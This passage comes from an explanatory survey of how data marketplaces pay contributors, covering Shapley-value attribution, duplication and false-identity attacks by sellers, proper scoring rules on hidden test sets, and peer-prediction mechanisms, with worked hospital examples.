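To calculate Shapley values, the market must estimate how well the model would do without some sellers' data. The usual method fills the gaps with guesses based on the remaining data. A copy of one farm's output makes that output easy to guess, so the copy earns credit even if the model doesn't use it. Falconer and colleagues instead fill each gap with values drawn from that seller's usual range, regardless of the other sellers' data. A seller is then paid only for the weight the model places on its own data.

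If a seller submits its series a second time with a little noise added, the regression gives the noisy copy a weight of zero, given enough observations, because the original contains the same information in cleaner form. The copy earns nothing, the other sellers' payments don't change, and the market still pays out everything it collects.

The apparent conflict with the result of Agarwal and colleagues arises because the noise lets the market tell the copy from the original. If two sellers held exactly the same series and one submitted it again unaltered, the market would have three identical columns, and the earlier argument would apply.

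The case study used simulated hourly output for nine wind farms in South Carolina from 2007 to 2013. One farm was the buyer, and Falconer and colleagues removed two others whose figures were nearly redundant with the buyer's own. Data from the remaining six farms, the sellers, reduced the error of the buyer's one-hour forecasts by 13.3% on new data. One seller then submitted four copies of its series. Under the usual Shapley method it earned more than any other seller, while under the new method its revenue stayed the same. It earned much less under the similarity rule than under the other rules, because neighbouring wind farms naturally produce similar figures.

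The new method also changes what honest sellers earn. The usual method paid the wind farms fairly evenly, while the new one paid more to two that were closely correlated with the buyer, apparently at the expense of a third. When sellers' figures are strongly correlated, the regression may not divide the weight among them reliably, and with few observations the payments can be erratic. Filling gaps without regard to the other figures can also produce combinations that never occur in reality, on which the model may behave oddly. The method doesn't carry over directly to hospitals that contribute different patients, since a patient's record has no weight of its own in the finished model.

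### Splitting data instead of copying it

False identities can raise a participant's payment even if nobody submits the same record twice. Suppose hospital D holds scans and hospital E holds the matching diagnoses. Together they are worth 30 points, and separately they are worth nothing, so the Shapley value gives each hospital $15,000. D then registers as two hospitals. One submits the scans, and the other submits the patient numbers that link them to the diagnoses. All three contributions are essential, so each earns $10,000 and D gets $20,000. With k essential identities, D would get k/(k + 1) of the total.

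Burnat and Davidson use an example of this kind to prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to every registered identity and remove the incentive to register false ones. Under the Banzhaf value, D would still get $15,000 with two identities and would lose money with three. But if the organiser scaled the payments up to the full value, D would gain exactly as much as under the Shapley value.

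They propose paying for distinct data instead of for identities. The organiser groups records that are identical or nearly so, then uses a standard version of each group to calculate the group's Shapley or similar value. In tests on synthetic data, a cheat who copied or nearly copied records earned 1.74 times the honest level under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times under the grouped version.

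If the organiser sets the similarity threshold for grouping too low, honest hospitals with similar patients share one payment, and if it sets the threshold too high, disguised copies go undetected. In further tests, the effect of the threshold differed between images and news articles. The organiser also needs a rule for splitting each group's payment. Paying the identities in a group equally would give A two-thirds of the $20,000 again. Paying whoever submitted the scans first would remove A's incentive to copy, but B might get nothing for scans that it honestly collected.

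Grouping also can't detect D's trick, because scans and patient numbers look nothing alike. Burnat and Davidson conclude that an organiser can catch this only with other evidence, such as identity checks, links between accounts or licence records. Lee and colleagues published a method in 2025 that protects against owners who divide a fixed dataset among shell companies, but it doesn't cover those who also copy or alter the data.

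### Misreporting during the valuation

Zheng and colleagues describe an attack in which a contributor switches data between the training runs used for valuation. These runs take place after the main training, and each uses a different combination of the contributors' batches of data. Identity checks don't help against this attack because the contributor uses only its real name.

Suppose A holds two batches of scans and C holds one. Either of A's batches is worth 12 points alone, both together are worth 20, and C's batch always adds 10. If everyone is honest, A's two batches earn a total of $20,000 and C's earns $10,000. Now A cheats in two kinds of run:

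- When the organiser asks for a model trained on just one of A's batches, A secretly uses both. The model scores 20 instead of 12, and each batch looks more valuable than it is.
- When the organiser asks for one of A's batches together with C's, A sends useless updates. The model scores 10 instead of 22, so C's batch seems to add little, and A's missing batch seems indispensable.

A's payment rises to $26,667 and C's falls to $3,333. The main model is as good as before, because the hospitals had already finished training it.

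Under the Shapley formula, A gains from a higher score if a combination includes a larger share of A's batches than of all batches, and from a lower score if it includes a smaller share. To tell which case applies, A needs to know only how many batches there are and which ones the organiser has asked for.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on data about rental flats, bank marketing and public health. They split each dataset into 11 or 12 batches among three contributors, who trained for one round, and repeated the experiment 90 times with a randomly chosen attacker. With the rental data, where contributors held different records of the same type, the attacker used all its data when it wanted a high score and corrupted its data when it wanted a low one. In the other two settings, where contributors held different kinds of information, it could only corrupt. The table shows how much the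 attacker's value rose:

| Valuation | Rental flats | Bank marketing | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |

So the two rules that resist copying, Banzhaf and leave-one-out, offer no protection here. Leave-one-out is especially easy to manipulate, because the attacker only has to ruin the models trained without one of its batches to make every batch look essential. The attacker's value was about 530 times the honest one, which was close to zero. Zheng and colleagues describe this as an increase of four orders of magnitude, which is true only of the percentage.

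The attack can also mislead an organiser that uses Shapley values to choose data. With the rental data, a model trained on the two highest-valued batches was 89.9% accurate when everyone was honest and 83.5% accurate after an attack.

Zheng and colleagues studied valuations that are weighted sums of the models' scores, a class that includes the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values. They found that such a valuation resists the attack if and only if it meets two conditions. It must ignore every model trained on only part of a contributor's data. And when a model uses all of a contributor's data, a better score must never reduce that contributor's value or increase the total value of the others. The contributor then has no partial runs to manipulate, and it wants the model to do well in the remaining runs.

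This makes honesty a contributor's best choice even if the others lie, provided the contributor believes its full, real dataset will produce the best model when combined with whatever the others submit. A contributor that knew how to score higher with doctored data would still have a reason to use it.

*Truth-Shapley*, their proposed rule, meets both conditions by calculating values in two stages. The first stage treats each hospital's dataset as a single unit and calculates ordinary Shapley values for the hospitals. The second divides each hospital's payment among its batches, based on how much the payment would have changed if the hospital had contributed fewer batches. A hospital can still lie in the second stage, but this only moves credit from one of its own batches to another.

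The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in the experiments. This result was guaranteed, because the simulated attacker misreports only where the formula rewards misreporting, and Truth-Shapley's formula never does.

Truth-Shapley does not always pay equally for equal batches. Suppose hospital A holds two batches and hospital B holds one, all containing the same scans. Calculating the Shapley value batch by batch would assign $6,667 to each batch. Truth-Shapley gives each hospital $10,000, so B's batch is worth twice as much as either of A's. This is an advantage when paying hospitals, because A can't earn more by submitting the same scans twice under its own name. But the first stage is still the ordinary Shapley value, so A can raise its total to $13,333 by registering its second batch under a false name.

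## Payment by performance on a hidden test set

Truth-Shapley keeps a hospital honest only if its real data earns the best score, and a hospital that knows the test cases can often score higher by altering its data. Suppose most of the organiser's test scans come from one brand of scanner, and a hospital has scans from that brand and another. If it drops the other brand's scans, its model may score higher and earn it a larger payment, but the organiser loses real scans that would have helped other patients.

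*Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures this effect on three small image datasets. In one, the task was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the training and test images had different mixes of background colours, which were unrelated to the digit. The researchers deleted training images until the mixes matched. They did the same with image quality in photos of cars and aeroplanes, and with artistic style in pictures of cats and dogs. Test accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.0 points, although the deletions only removed information. With the digits, deleting good images raised accuracy more than deleting the same number of mislabelled ones.

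Measures that need no test data don't solve the problem. Sim and colleagues review several, such as the number of records or the "volume" of a dataset, which is larger when its records are more varied. A hospital can raise all of them by adding data, even copies. If each record has ten features, submitting the data twice multiplies the volume by 32. (Sim and colleagues give the factor for k copies as √k, which is right only for a single feature.) Volume also ignores the labels, so a hospital could send scans with invented diagnoses and get full credit. They conclude that payment must depend on something contributors don't know when they submit, such as a hidden test set.

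### The logarithmic scoring rule

The organiser also needs a score that is highest only when the data is honest, and accuracy is not one. If a hospital's data implies a 67% chance that the next patient is ill, the model predicts "ill". If the hospital alters its data to raise the forecast to 99%, the model still predicts "ill" and its accuracy is unchanged.

A *proper scoring rule* pays forecasters so that their expected payment is highest when they report what they believe. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A confident forecast scores close to zero if it is right and far below zero if it is wrong.

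The proof that honesty is best takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that outcome x has probability p(x) but reports q(x). The expected loss from misreporting is

Σ p(x)·ln p(x) − Σ p(x)·ln q(x) = −Σ p(x)·ln[ q(x)/p(x) ].

Since ln y is never more than y − 1, and equals it only when y = 1, this loss is at least

−Σ p(x)·[ q(x)/p(x) − 1 ] = −Σ [ q(x) − p(x) ] = −(1 − 1) = 0.

It is zero only if q and p are the same. x can be one test case or the results of a whole test set.

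Hospitals submit data, which the organiser converts into a forecast with a Bayesian model. The model starts from a *prior*, a belief held before seeing any data, and updates it with each record. If a hospital accepts the model and the prior, its real data produces exactly the forecast the hospital believes, and it cannot expect any other data to score higher.

Suppose a hospital has seen 7 positives in 10 cases, and the prior treats every rate of illness from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The forecast for the next case is then (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.667, and the expected score on one hidden case is

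0.667·ln 0.667 + 0.333·ln 0.333 = −0.6365.

If the hospital submits its data three times, the organiser sees 21 positives in 30 cases and forecasts 22/32 = 0.6875. The hospital still believes 0.667, so it expects a score of

0.667·ln 0.6875 + 0.333·ln 0.3125 = −0.6375.

The average penalty for tripling the data is only 0.001. A forecast made without data would score ln 0.5 = −0.693. The honest data improves on that by 0.0566 and the tripled data by 0.0556. If the organiser pays $10,000 per unit of improvement, the hospital receives $566 for the honest data and $556 for the tripled data. The copying hospital beats the honest score whenever the hidden case is positive, which happens two times out of three. It still does worse on average because it loses slightly more than twice as much on a negative case as it gains on a positive one.

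A larger test set increases the penalty if the organiser scores the probability of all the results together:

| Hidden cases | Value of honest data | Value of tripled data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.317 | 10% |
| Unlimited | 0.637 | 0.264 | 59% |

Tripling the data makes the model overconfident about the rate of illness, and a large test set gives a precise estimate of that rate. The organiser could instead score each case separately and take the average. Honest reporting would still be best, but the expected penalty for tripling the data would stay at 0.001 however many cases the test set had, and a larger test set would only reduce the effect of chance.

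When outcomes are yes/no, the organiser also can't use a single hidden case to find out how much data a forecast is based on. A hospital that has seen one patient, who was ill, gets a forecast of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.667, the same as the hospital with ten patients. Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014), in *Elicitation for Aggregation*, proved that no payment based on one such case can distinguish the two hospitals. With two hidden cases, the organiser can also ask how likely they are to have the same result. The hospital with ten patients would say 59%, and the one with a single patient would say 67%. For some other kinds of data, including normally distributed measurements, one hidden case is enough.

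Sim and colleagues state that any submission that changes the model's parameters lowers the expected payment, but their proof shows this only for submissions that change the forecast for the hidden data. With one hidden case, or with cases scored separately, the ten-patient hospital could send a single positive record without lowering its expected payment.

### Paying for influence on the test error

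An earlier approach pays for each record according to how much it reduces the model's error on the organiser's test data. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, consider many contributors who each supply one record, and who can either make the effort to observe something or invent a value. The organiser trains a model on all the records, then retrains it without record j. The *influence* of j is

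test error without j − test error with j,

and the payment is proportional to it. This is leave-one-out payment for single records.

They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if contributors think their own errors average out to zero. Only the second term depends on what contributor j reports, so j wants the final model to be as accurate as possible. A contributor who knows nothing else about the truth can do no better than report what it saw.

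The last condition is strong. Suppose the organiser wants to estimate an average, the first four records average 10, and a fifth contributor observes 11. An honest report moves the estimate to 10.2. If all five observations are equally reliable, 10.2 is also the contributor's best guess at the truth, so it should report honestly. But if the contributor can see the current estimate and has a much better instrument than the others, it may be sure that the truth is 11. It would then do best to report 15, which moves the estimate to 11.

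Retraining the model for every record takes a lot of computation, so the usual shortcut is to estimate influence from gradients. These estimates always average zero over the training records, so the organiser would pay the group nothing in total, however useful its data. Richardson and colleagues add a correction that removes this problem. In tests on one synthetic and five real datasets, the average error was between 0.5% and 16% for the shortcut and below 0.3% for the corrected version.

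If records arrive one at a time, their influences add up to the total reduction in error, so the organiser can plan its budget. In practice the organiser would process records in batches, and the sum would no longer match the total. For example, a model might start from 500 random records and receive 1,500 real ones in batches of 100. Under Richardson and colleagues' formula, contributors would then be paid for 81% of the improvement if the organiser values each record by removing it from its batch, and for 123% if it values each record by adding it to the earlier batches. The organiser can calculate these ratios and rescale the payments. Early records earn far more than later ones, which gives contributors a reason to report promptly.

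The same analysis shows what happens to contributors who invent their records. Let p be the share of honest records, n the total number, and r the average squared gap between the predictions of a model trained on honest records and one trained on invented records. The expected influence is roughly

2r(1 − p)²/n for an honest record and −2rp(1 − p)/n for an invented one.

Invented records always lose money. If 80% of records are honest, an invented one loses four times what an honest one earns. But as the share of honest records approaches 100%, the payment for each falls towards zero. The organiser therefore has to estimate the cost of making an observation and scale payments up to cover it.

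All this requires independent test data. If the organiser builds the test set from the reports themselves, honest records earn more than invented ones only if

p > 1/2 + (E_honest − E_invented)/(2r),

where each E is the error that remains when a model is trained and tested on one kind of record. Real measurements are often messier than invented ones, which pushes the threshold above one half. If the errors are 1.0 and 0.2 and r is 2, at least 70% of the records must be honest. The experiments tested the approximations and the batch formulas, but not whether contributors would find a way to cheat.

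### Shapley values on a hidden test set

Sim and colleagues combine the logarithmic rule with Shapley values. They build on an earlier version of the paper by Chen, Qi and colleagues, which scored each contributor's dataset on its own and so ignored overlap between datasets. Under that scoring, in one of Sim and colleagues' tests, a contributor whose 250 records were all copied from another contributor scored slightly higher than one with 300 records that nobody else had (0.135 against 0.131). With Shapley values, the contributor with copied records scored 0.042 and the one with unique records scored 0.049.

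In their mechanism, the value of a group C of contributors is

v(C) = ln p(T | data of C) − ln p(T),

where T is the hidden test set. This is the logarithmic score of the forecast made from the group's data, minus the score of the forecast made from the prior alone. The organiser calculates v for every group and pays each contributor its Shapley value, or another semivalue.

Suppose hospital A has 7 positives in 10 cases, hospital B has 13 in 20, and the hidden set has 6 in 10. With the uniform prior, A's data is worth 0.628, B's is worth 0.798, and the two together are worth 0.816. A adds 0.628 if it joins first and 0.018 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.323, and B's is 0.493. At $10,000 per unit, A receives about $3,230 and B about $4,930.

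The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. All contributors agree on a Bayesian model, including the prior and the way each contributor's data and the hidden data relate to it.
2. They believe that the hidden data fits this model.
3. Each believes that the other contributors' submissions fit it too, which in practice means that the others are honest.

The proof extends the one above. In any group that includes A, if everyone is honest, the group's forecast is the one A would make after seeing all the group's data. So if the others are honest, A expects the group to score highest when A's own data is real. A's semivalue is a weighted sum of the scores of groups that include A minus the scores of groups that don't. The weights are never negative, and A's submission can't affect the scores of groups without A. Honesty therefore maximises A's expected semivalue, so everyone being honest is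 an equilibrium.

Shapley values add up to v for the whole group, and the expected value of v is highest when everyone's data is real, so no other equilibrium has a higher expected total payment. Sim and colleagues infer that every contributor will prefer the honest equilibrium. That doesn't follow, because one contributor might be paid more in another equilibrium even if the total is smaller. They also prove that a lie lowers the liar's expected payment by at least as much as anyone else's, so a hospital can't expect to overtake a rival by lying.

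"Honest" data here means data that captures everything the contributor knows. A hospital may therefore correct outliers, or add rotated copies of a scan if it knows that rotation doesn't change the diagnosis. Sim and colleagues suggest that the organiser make such additions itself, so that hospitals have no reason to.

Payments can be negative, because real data may fit the hidden cases badly by chance. Promising that nobody will ever have to pay encourages fabrication. Suppose a hospital with no data invents 10 cases, 7 of them positive, and there is one hidden case. Without the promise, the hospital expects to lose 0.059. If the organiser replaces negative payments with zero, the hospital expects to gain 0.144, three-quarters of the 0.192 that a hospital with ten real cases would expect. Capping payments from above also weakens the guarantee, which matters to an organiser with a fixed budget.

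### Tests with dishonest contributors

Sim and colleagues tested the mechanism with three contributors on four datasets: synthetic data, heart disease records, power plant readings and images of blood cells. Two contributors were always honest. The third tried honesty and five kinds of dishonesty: sending only half its data, corrupting its labels, sending everything three times, adding invented records with false labels, and adding noise to the inputs.

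Honesty earned the highest Shapley value on the first three datasets. On the blood cell images, submitting everything three times earned slightly more. The prior there was very vague, so the model was less certain than it should have been, and the copies made up for that. In a further run on the same images with six contributors, copying raised the Shapley value from 1.160 to 1.167, although Sim and colleagues describe honesty as the best strategy in that run. With 20 contributors and synthetic data, honesty and copying were practically equal, at 0.01608 and 0.01605, while inventing records led to a negative payment.

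The paper also tests cases that violate its assumptions. Honesty remained the best strategy on most datasets when the hidden data differed slightly from what the model assumed, or covered a different mix of cases. But when a lot of noise was added to the hidden set's labels, contributors earned more by sending half their data or corrupting their own labels. This made the forecasts more cautious, and cautious forecasts lose less when the test labels are wrong.

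For example, if 30% of the test labels are wrong, the hospital with 7 positives in 10 cases should expect only 57% of the labels to be positive. Its honest forecast of 67% is then too confident. The expected value of its data on one hidden case falls from 0.057 to −0.013, so it would do better to send nothing.

Dishonesty by other contributors has a similar effect. When a second contributor corrupted a small share of its labels, honesty was still usually the first contributor's best strategy. But when 10% of the second contributor's labels were wrong in the synthetic data, or 6% in the blood cell images, the first could gain by submitting its own data several times to outweigh the errors.

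The organiser can reduce this dependence by giving more weight to small groups. In the extreme case, it pays each contributor based only on its own data. Honesty is then best whatever the others submit, as long as the first two assumptions hold, but the payment no longer accounts for overlap.

### Scoring contributors on one another's data

In Sim and colleagues' variant, an organiser without a test set randomly sets aside a quarter of each contributor's data. It then calculates the Shapley values several times, using a different contributor's set-aside data as the test set each time. A contributor's reward is the sum of its Shapley values over every round except the one tested on its own data.

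Without that exception, a contributor could submit data designed to predict itself. A hospital with two measurements could replace both with their average, so that either one would perfectly predict the other if the organiser set it aside. When Sim and colleagues also scored contributors on their own data, adding invented records earned more than honesty on the synthetic dataset. With the exception, honesty earned the most on all three datasets in their main test. When the organiser set aside half the data instead of a quarter, copying records earned more than honesty on the synthetic dataset, probably because the copies made up for records left out of training. Sim and colleagues therefore recommend setting aside only a small share of the data.

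The variant can pay two hospitals different amounts for identical data, because each is scored partly on the other's set-aside records. A dishonest hospital can also reduce the others' rewards, since its false records become part of their test. In the experiments, a contributor that added invented records lowered the payments to both honest contributors, whereas under the original mechanism their payments usually rose when it cheated. Some other schemes without a test set skip the Shapley calculation and pay each contributor according to how well its data predicts the others' data.

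### How demanding the assumptions are

In the first example, tripling the data lost money only because the hospital accepted the uniform prior. If the hospital instead expects 70% of cases to be positive, the rate in its own data, honest data has an expected score of −0.6134 and tripled data −0.6112, so copying gains twice what it lost before. Sim and colleagues suggest that contributors agree on the prior in advance, using public or past data. But Chen, Qi and colleagues found that the choice of prior strongly affected the size of their similar score, though it barely affected how the score ranked datasets. That is awkward for a payment rule, since the organiser pays by the size of the score.

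The guarantee also covers only Bayesian models, which limits its use for reading scans. For the blood cells, Sim and colleagues used an existing image network to reduce each picture to 50 numbers, then applied a simple Bayesian model to them. The slowest experiment used a neural network with a single layer of 100 units and took about an hour to value the eight groups that three contributors can form. At that rate, valuing the 256 groups that eight hospitals can form would take about 32 hours. Valuing only a sample of the groups reduces the work and preserves the incentives on average.

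Sim and colleagues assume that each contributor has one identity, which the organiser can check, for example through business registration. If it can't, the hidden test set gives little protection. In the example with hospitals A and B, if A submits its ten cases again under a second name, its total Shapley value rises from 0.323 to 0.452 and B's falls from 0.493 to 0.368. Giving more weight to small groups protects against other people's lies but makes false names more profitable. If the organiser paid for each dataset on its own, a second name would double A's payment.

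**The organiser must be trusted.** It could show the test set to a favoured hospital, or choose test cases that suit it. It may not even need to touch the test data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes an attack on influence-based payment in which an attacker alters the trained model so that chosen records rise to the top of the influence ranking. The model's accuracy on the test set stays about the same, so a contributor who checked only accuracy would not notice. Sim and colleagues suggest third-party platforms, contracts and checks as safeguards.

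Even an honestly collected test set can be biased, and Chen, Shen and Zheng warn in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* that contributors may then bias their data to match. Keeping the test set secret prevents this only if contributors can't guess the bias. If a rural clinic knows that the test scans come from the large teaching hospital that runs the consortium, it may leave out the patients least like that hospital's without seeing any of the scans.

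## Payment by agreement with other contributors' data

If an organiser has no test set, or the hospitals don't trust it to keep one honestly, it can only check a hospital's data against the other hospitals' data. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser showed how to base a payment rule on this comparison, and called it *peer prediction*. The rule treats each contributor's report as a forecast of another contributor's report, and pays according to how accurate the forecast is.

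### Reports as forecasts

Suppose each contributor holds one patient's record, which shows whether the patient has a rare condition. Nobody knows exactly how common the condition is, but everyone expects a rate of about 10%. A contributor whose patient is ill estimates an 18% chance that another contributor's patient is ill, while one whose patient is healthy estimates 9%.

Paying a dollar whenever two reports agree would lead a contributor with an ill patient to falsely report "healthy", because it still thinks the other report is 82% likely to be "healthy".

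Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, explain how peer prediction avoids this. The organiser works out the forecast that each report implies, here 18% or 9%, and scores it against another contributor's report. They use the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. It pays twice the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities:

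| Own report | Other report is "ill" | Other report is "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" (forecast 18%) | −0.34 | 0.93 |
| "Healthy" (forecast 9%) | −0.65 | 0.98 |

A contributor with an ill patient now expects a payment of 0.702 for an honest report and 0.686 for a lie. The difference is twice the square of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is zero if one contributor's record gives no information about anyone else's.

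Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but there is also a worse one. If everyone reports "healthy" regardless of what they saw, each contributor receives 0.98, which is more than honest contributors expect, and nobody gains by switching.

### Answers that people want to hide

The table also leaks information. A contributor who reports "healthy" and receives −0.65 knows that the other patient is ill. People with something to hide may therefore lie or refuse to answer, and the organiser can't check whether the answers are true. The survey methods described earlier ruled out such lies, but Ghosh and colleagues allow for them.

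The organiser adds up the "yes" answers, counting anyone who declines as a "no", and adds random noise to the total. It then pays each participant according to how well the forecast implied by their answer predicts the noisy average of everyone else's answers. The noise hides each person's answer from outsiders and other participants. The organiser scales the payments so that lying earns nothing or less on average and honest answers earn enough to cover nearly everyone's privacy cost. In equilibrium, everyone takes part and tells the truth except a small share of people with very high privacy costs. The organiser has to know the prior for the answers, but needs only a rough upper bound on the privacy costs.

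With more participants, the organiser can add more noise for the same accuracy, so each person needs less compensation. Suppose the organiser wants an estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and each person's privacy cost is at most $100 times the strength of the privacy loss. Covering that cost takes about $6 each for 1,000 people or 60 cents each for 10,000, which is $6,000 in total either way. Ghosh and colleagues also consider a stronger assumption, that people mind only as much as the published result could change an observer's beliefs about them. The total is then about $1,400 for 1,000 people and $140 for 10,000. These totals exclude the cost of contacting people.

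### Paying for the squared gap

Honest reports are of little use if the contributor made no effort to get them right. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, designed a payment that controls effort. Each contributor measures one quantity, and the organiser estimates the same quantity from everyone else's reports. The payment is

c − d · (report − estimate from the others)².

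Suppose a hospital that spends e dollars on a measurement gets a result whose error has variance 400/e. Spending $100 gives a variance of 4, and spending $200 gives 2. If the estimate from the others has a variance of 1, the hospital's expected payment is

c − d · (400/e + 1).

The hospital can't change the 1, so it picks the e that minimises d·400/e + e. This gives e = 20·√d, so the organiser sets d to 25 to make the hospital spend $100, and would have to set d to 100 to make it spend $200. With d at 25 and e at 100, the expected deduction is 25 × 5 = $125. A base payment c of $225 therefore leaves an expected payment of $100, which covers the hospital's cost.

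| Hospital spends | Variance | Expected payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 8 | $0 | −$50 |
| $100 | 4 | $100 | $0 |
| $200 | 2 | $150 | −$50 |

Each contributor's best effort is the same however hard the others work, because the others' errors only add a constant to the deduction. Cai and colleagues prove that the organiser does as well as if it could order each contributor to make a given effort and reimburse only the cost. The result holds for linear regression and several related methods when there are at least two contributors.

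The weak point of this contract is the figure of 400, because the organiser must know how each hospital's spending translates into accuracy. Clinton and colleagues object that such a formula may be unknown or may not exist. If the hospital's variance were really 900/e, it could do no better under the same contract than spend $150 and be paid $50, so it would refuse to take part. If the variance were 100/e, the hospital would spend only $50 and make a profit of $100.

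The model also assumes that a contributor can choose its effort but cannot alter its result. If it could, a hospital that knew the others were all adding 2 to their figures would do best to add 2 to its own.

### Paying for mutual information

In *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, Chen and colleagues extend the idea from single reports to whole datasets, which contributors can alter in any way they like. Their score for a hospital is

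s = ln [ p(others' data, given this hospital's data) / p(others' data) ].

This is the logarithmic score from the last section, with the other hospitals' data in place of the hidden test set. When everyone is honest, its average is the *mutual information* between the two datasets, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the others are honest, a hospital can't raise its expected score by altering its data.

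Scores can be negative, so the organiser finds the lowest possible score L and the highest possible score R, and pays each hospital

its share of the budget × (s − L) / (R − L).

Take the hospitals from the last section, where A had 7 positives in 10 cases, B had 13 in 20, and every rate of illness was equally likely beforehand. With samples of these sizes, L is −15.2 and R is 2.0. If A's share of the budget is $10,000, its payment depends on what it submits:

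| A's submission | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, 7 positives in 10 | 0.84 | $9,319 |
| Invented data, 5 positives in 10 | 0.52 | $9,136 |
| Invented data, 1 positive in 10 | −3.23 | $6,960 |

The rescaling guarantees that nobody pays in and that payments stay within the budget, but it leaves little difference between the payments for honest and fake data. A hospital with no patients could have invented an even split and earned 98% of the honest payment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody without data can submit fakes and still make money, and that using several accounts makes this worse. They assume that the organiser can verify identities. Their method also doesn't guarantee that a more informative dataset earns more. With only two hospitals, both always get the same score, even though B has twice as many cases.

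The method also works only for some kinds of data. The organiser needs a statistical model that everyone accepts, and must be able to calculate what any dataset implies about the model's unknown parameters. These parameters must account for every connection between the datasets, which they don't if two hospitals treated the same patients. L and R are easy to find when the parameters can take only a finite number of values. For the *exponential family*, which includes the normal distribution and most textbook ones, they can be found only in some cases. For example, to estimate the average of normally distributed data, the organiser needs a limit on the number of records. An organiser that buys new data every day can avoid the problem by paying a day late and using a different score, which has fixed limits for any distribution.

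The basic guarantee is only that honesty pays at least as well as lying. Chen and colleagues give conditions under which any submission that changes the organiser's conclusions loses money. They say that these conditions fail for the average of normally distributed data, where the payment would penalise copied or withheld records but perhaps not shifted values. That looks too pessimistic, because by their own formula shifting the values changes the forecast of the other hospitals' data, which should lower the expected score.

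### Why ordinary comparisons reward invented data

An organiser without a statistical model might use a *two-sample test* to check whether a hospital's records look like everyone else's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of records below each possible value in the two datasets and measures the largest gap. The organiser could pay more for a smaller gap.

But a hospital can often shrink the gap by inventing records. Suppose everyone thinks a rate of illness near 50% is more likely than an extreme one, and a hospital has a single record, which is positive. Its data is 100% positive, but it would guess that about 60% of the others' records are positive, so it expects an average gap of 40 percentage points. If it adds an invented negative record, its data becomes 50% positive, and the expected gap falls to about 19 points.

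In simulations by Clinton and colleagues with yes/no data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Cramér–von Mises test and a plain comparison of averages each rewarded at least one way of padding the data. With normally distributed data, only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did, when the contributor placed invented records between its real ones. This smooths the steps in the contributor's cumulative distribution curve, which tends to reduce the largest gap between that curve and the one it is compared with. The earlier method by Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, designed for normally distributed data, compared averages.

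### A loss that padding cannot reduce

Clinton and colleagues replace the direct comparison with a guess that the organiser makes on the contributor's behalf. Suppose the hospitals are submitting tumour widths. For each hospital, the organiser:

1. Picks one record at random from the other hospitals' data, say 14 mm.
2. Uses the hospital's own data, and the agreed prior, to guess what share of the others' remaining records are at or below 14 mm.
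3. Calculates the actual share.
4. Squares the difference, which gives a loss between 0 and 1.

If the guess is 40% and the actual share is 43%, the loss is 0.03², or 0.0009. The hospital receives its share of the budget multiplied by one minus the loss.

Honesty is provably best for the hospital if the others are honest, because the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the expected value given everything the hospital knows. The organiser's formula produces this guess from the real data, so fake data can't produce a better one. In the example with one positive record, the organiser forecasts 60%. Adding an invented negative record would move the forecast to 50%, away from what the hospital believes.

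Honest hospitals also do better with more data, as long as an extra record would change the forecast. For continuous measurements, the expected loss of an honest hospital with n records, compared with N others, is at most

(1/6) · (1/n + 1/N).

If a true share F of all patients fall below the comparison point, the share in a sample of n records has variance F(1 − F)/n, and the share in the others' N records has variance F(1 − F)/N. Because the comparison point is itself a random patient, F is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and F(1 − F) averages 1/6. The average loss therefore never falls below 1/(6N), however much data the hospital has, because the others' data is also a sample.

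For images and text, the organiser first converts each record into numbers with an existing neural network, calculates a loss for each number, and takes the average. A prior for such data is hard to write down, so Clinton and colleagues also offer a version without one. The guess in step 2 is then simply the share of the hospital's own records below the comparison point. Honesty is now only approximately best, and the most a hospital can gain by lying is

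(1/4) · (1/n + 1/N).

The organiser can reduce this by adding some of the others' records to the hospital's before making the guess.

### Fakes from generative models

Clinton and colleagues tested the version without a prior on generated text and images. In the text experiment, contributors held real questions about Wikipedia articles. One contributor gave its questions to Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, five at a time, asked for five more in the same style, and submitted real and invented questions together. In the image experiment, a small image generator made a new flower photograph from each real one. The invented records doubled the size of the dataset in both cases:

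| Real records | Loss if honest | Loss if padded |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 2,500 questions | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 photographs | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

The honest loss for 500 questions matches the 0.00034 given by the formula above. Padding the data raised the loss in every case, but the ordinary two-sample tests also caught the fakes, so the support for the new loss comes from the proofs and the simulations. The generators were also small, and a better one should produce fakes that are harder to detect. Since the method checks one number at a time, a fake would pass if each of its numbers looked typical, even if the combination never occurs in reality. If the network reads only the scan, a hospital could also attach invented diagnoses without raising its loss.

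Not all generated data is dishonest, since the definition of honesty that Sim and colleagues use can also cover synthetic records.

The money at stake is again small. If a hospital's share is $10,000, padding 500 real records with 500 fakes reduces its payment from $9,997 to $9,989. The reward for collecting more data is also small. One more record lowers the loss by about 1/(6n²), so if a scan costs $3, a hospital with a $10,000 share has no reason to collect more than about 23 scans. Clinton and colleagues state a similar condition for their market in costly data, that the payment at stake must cover the cost of the last record.

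### Federated learning without a test set

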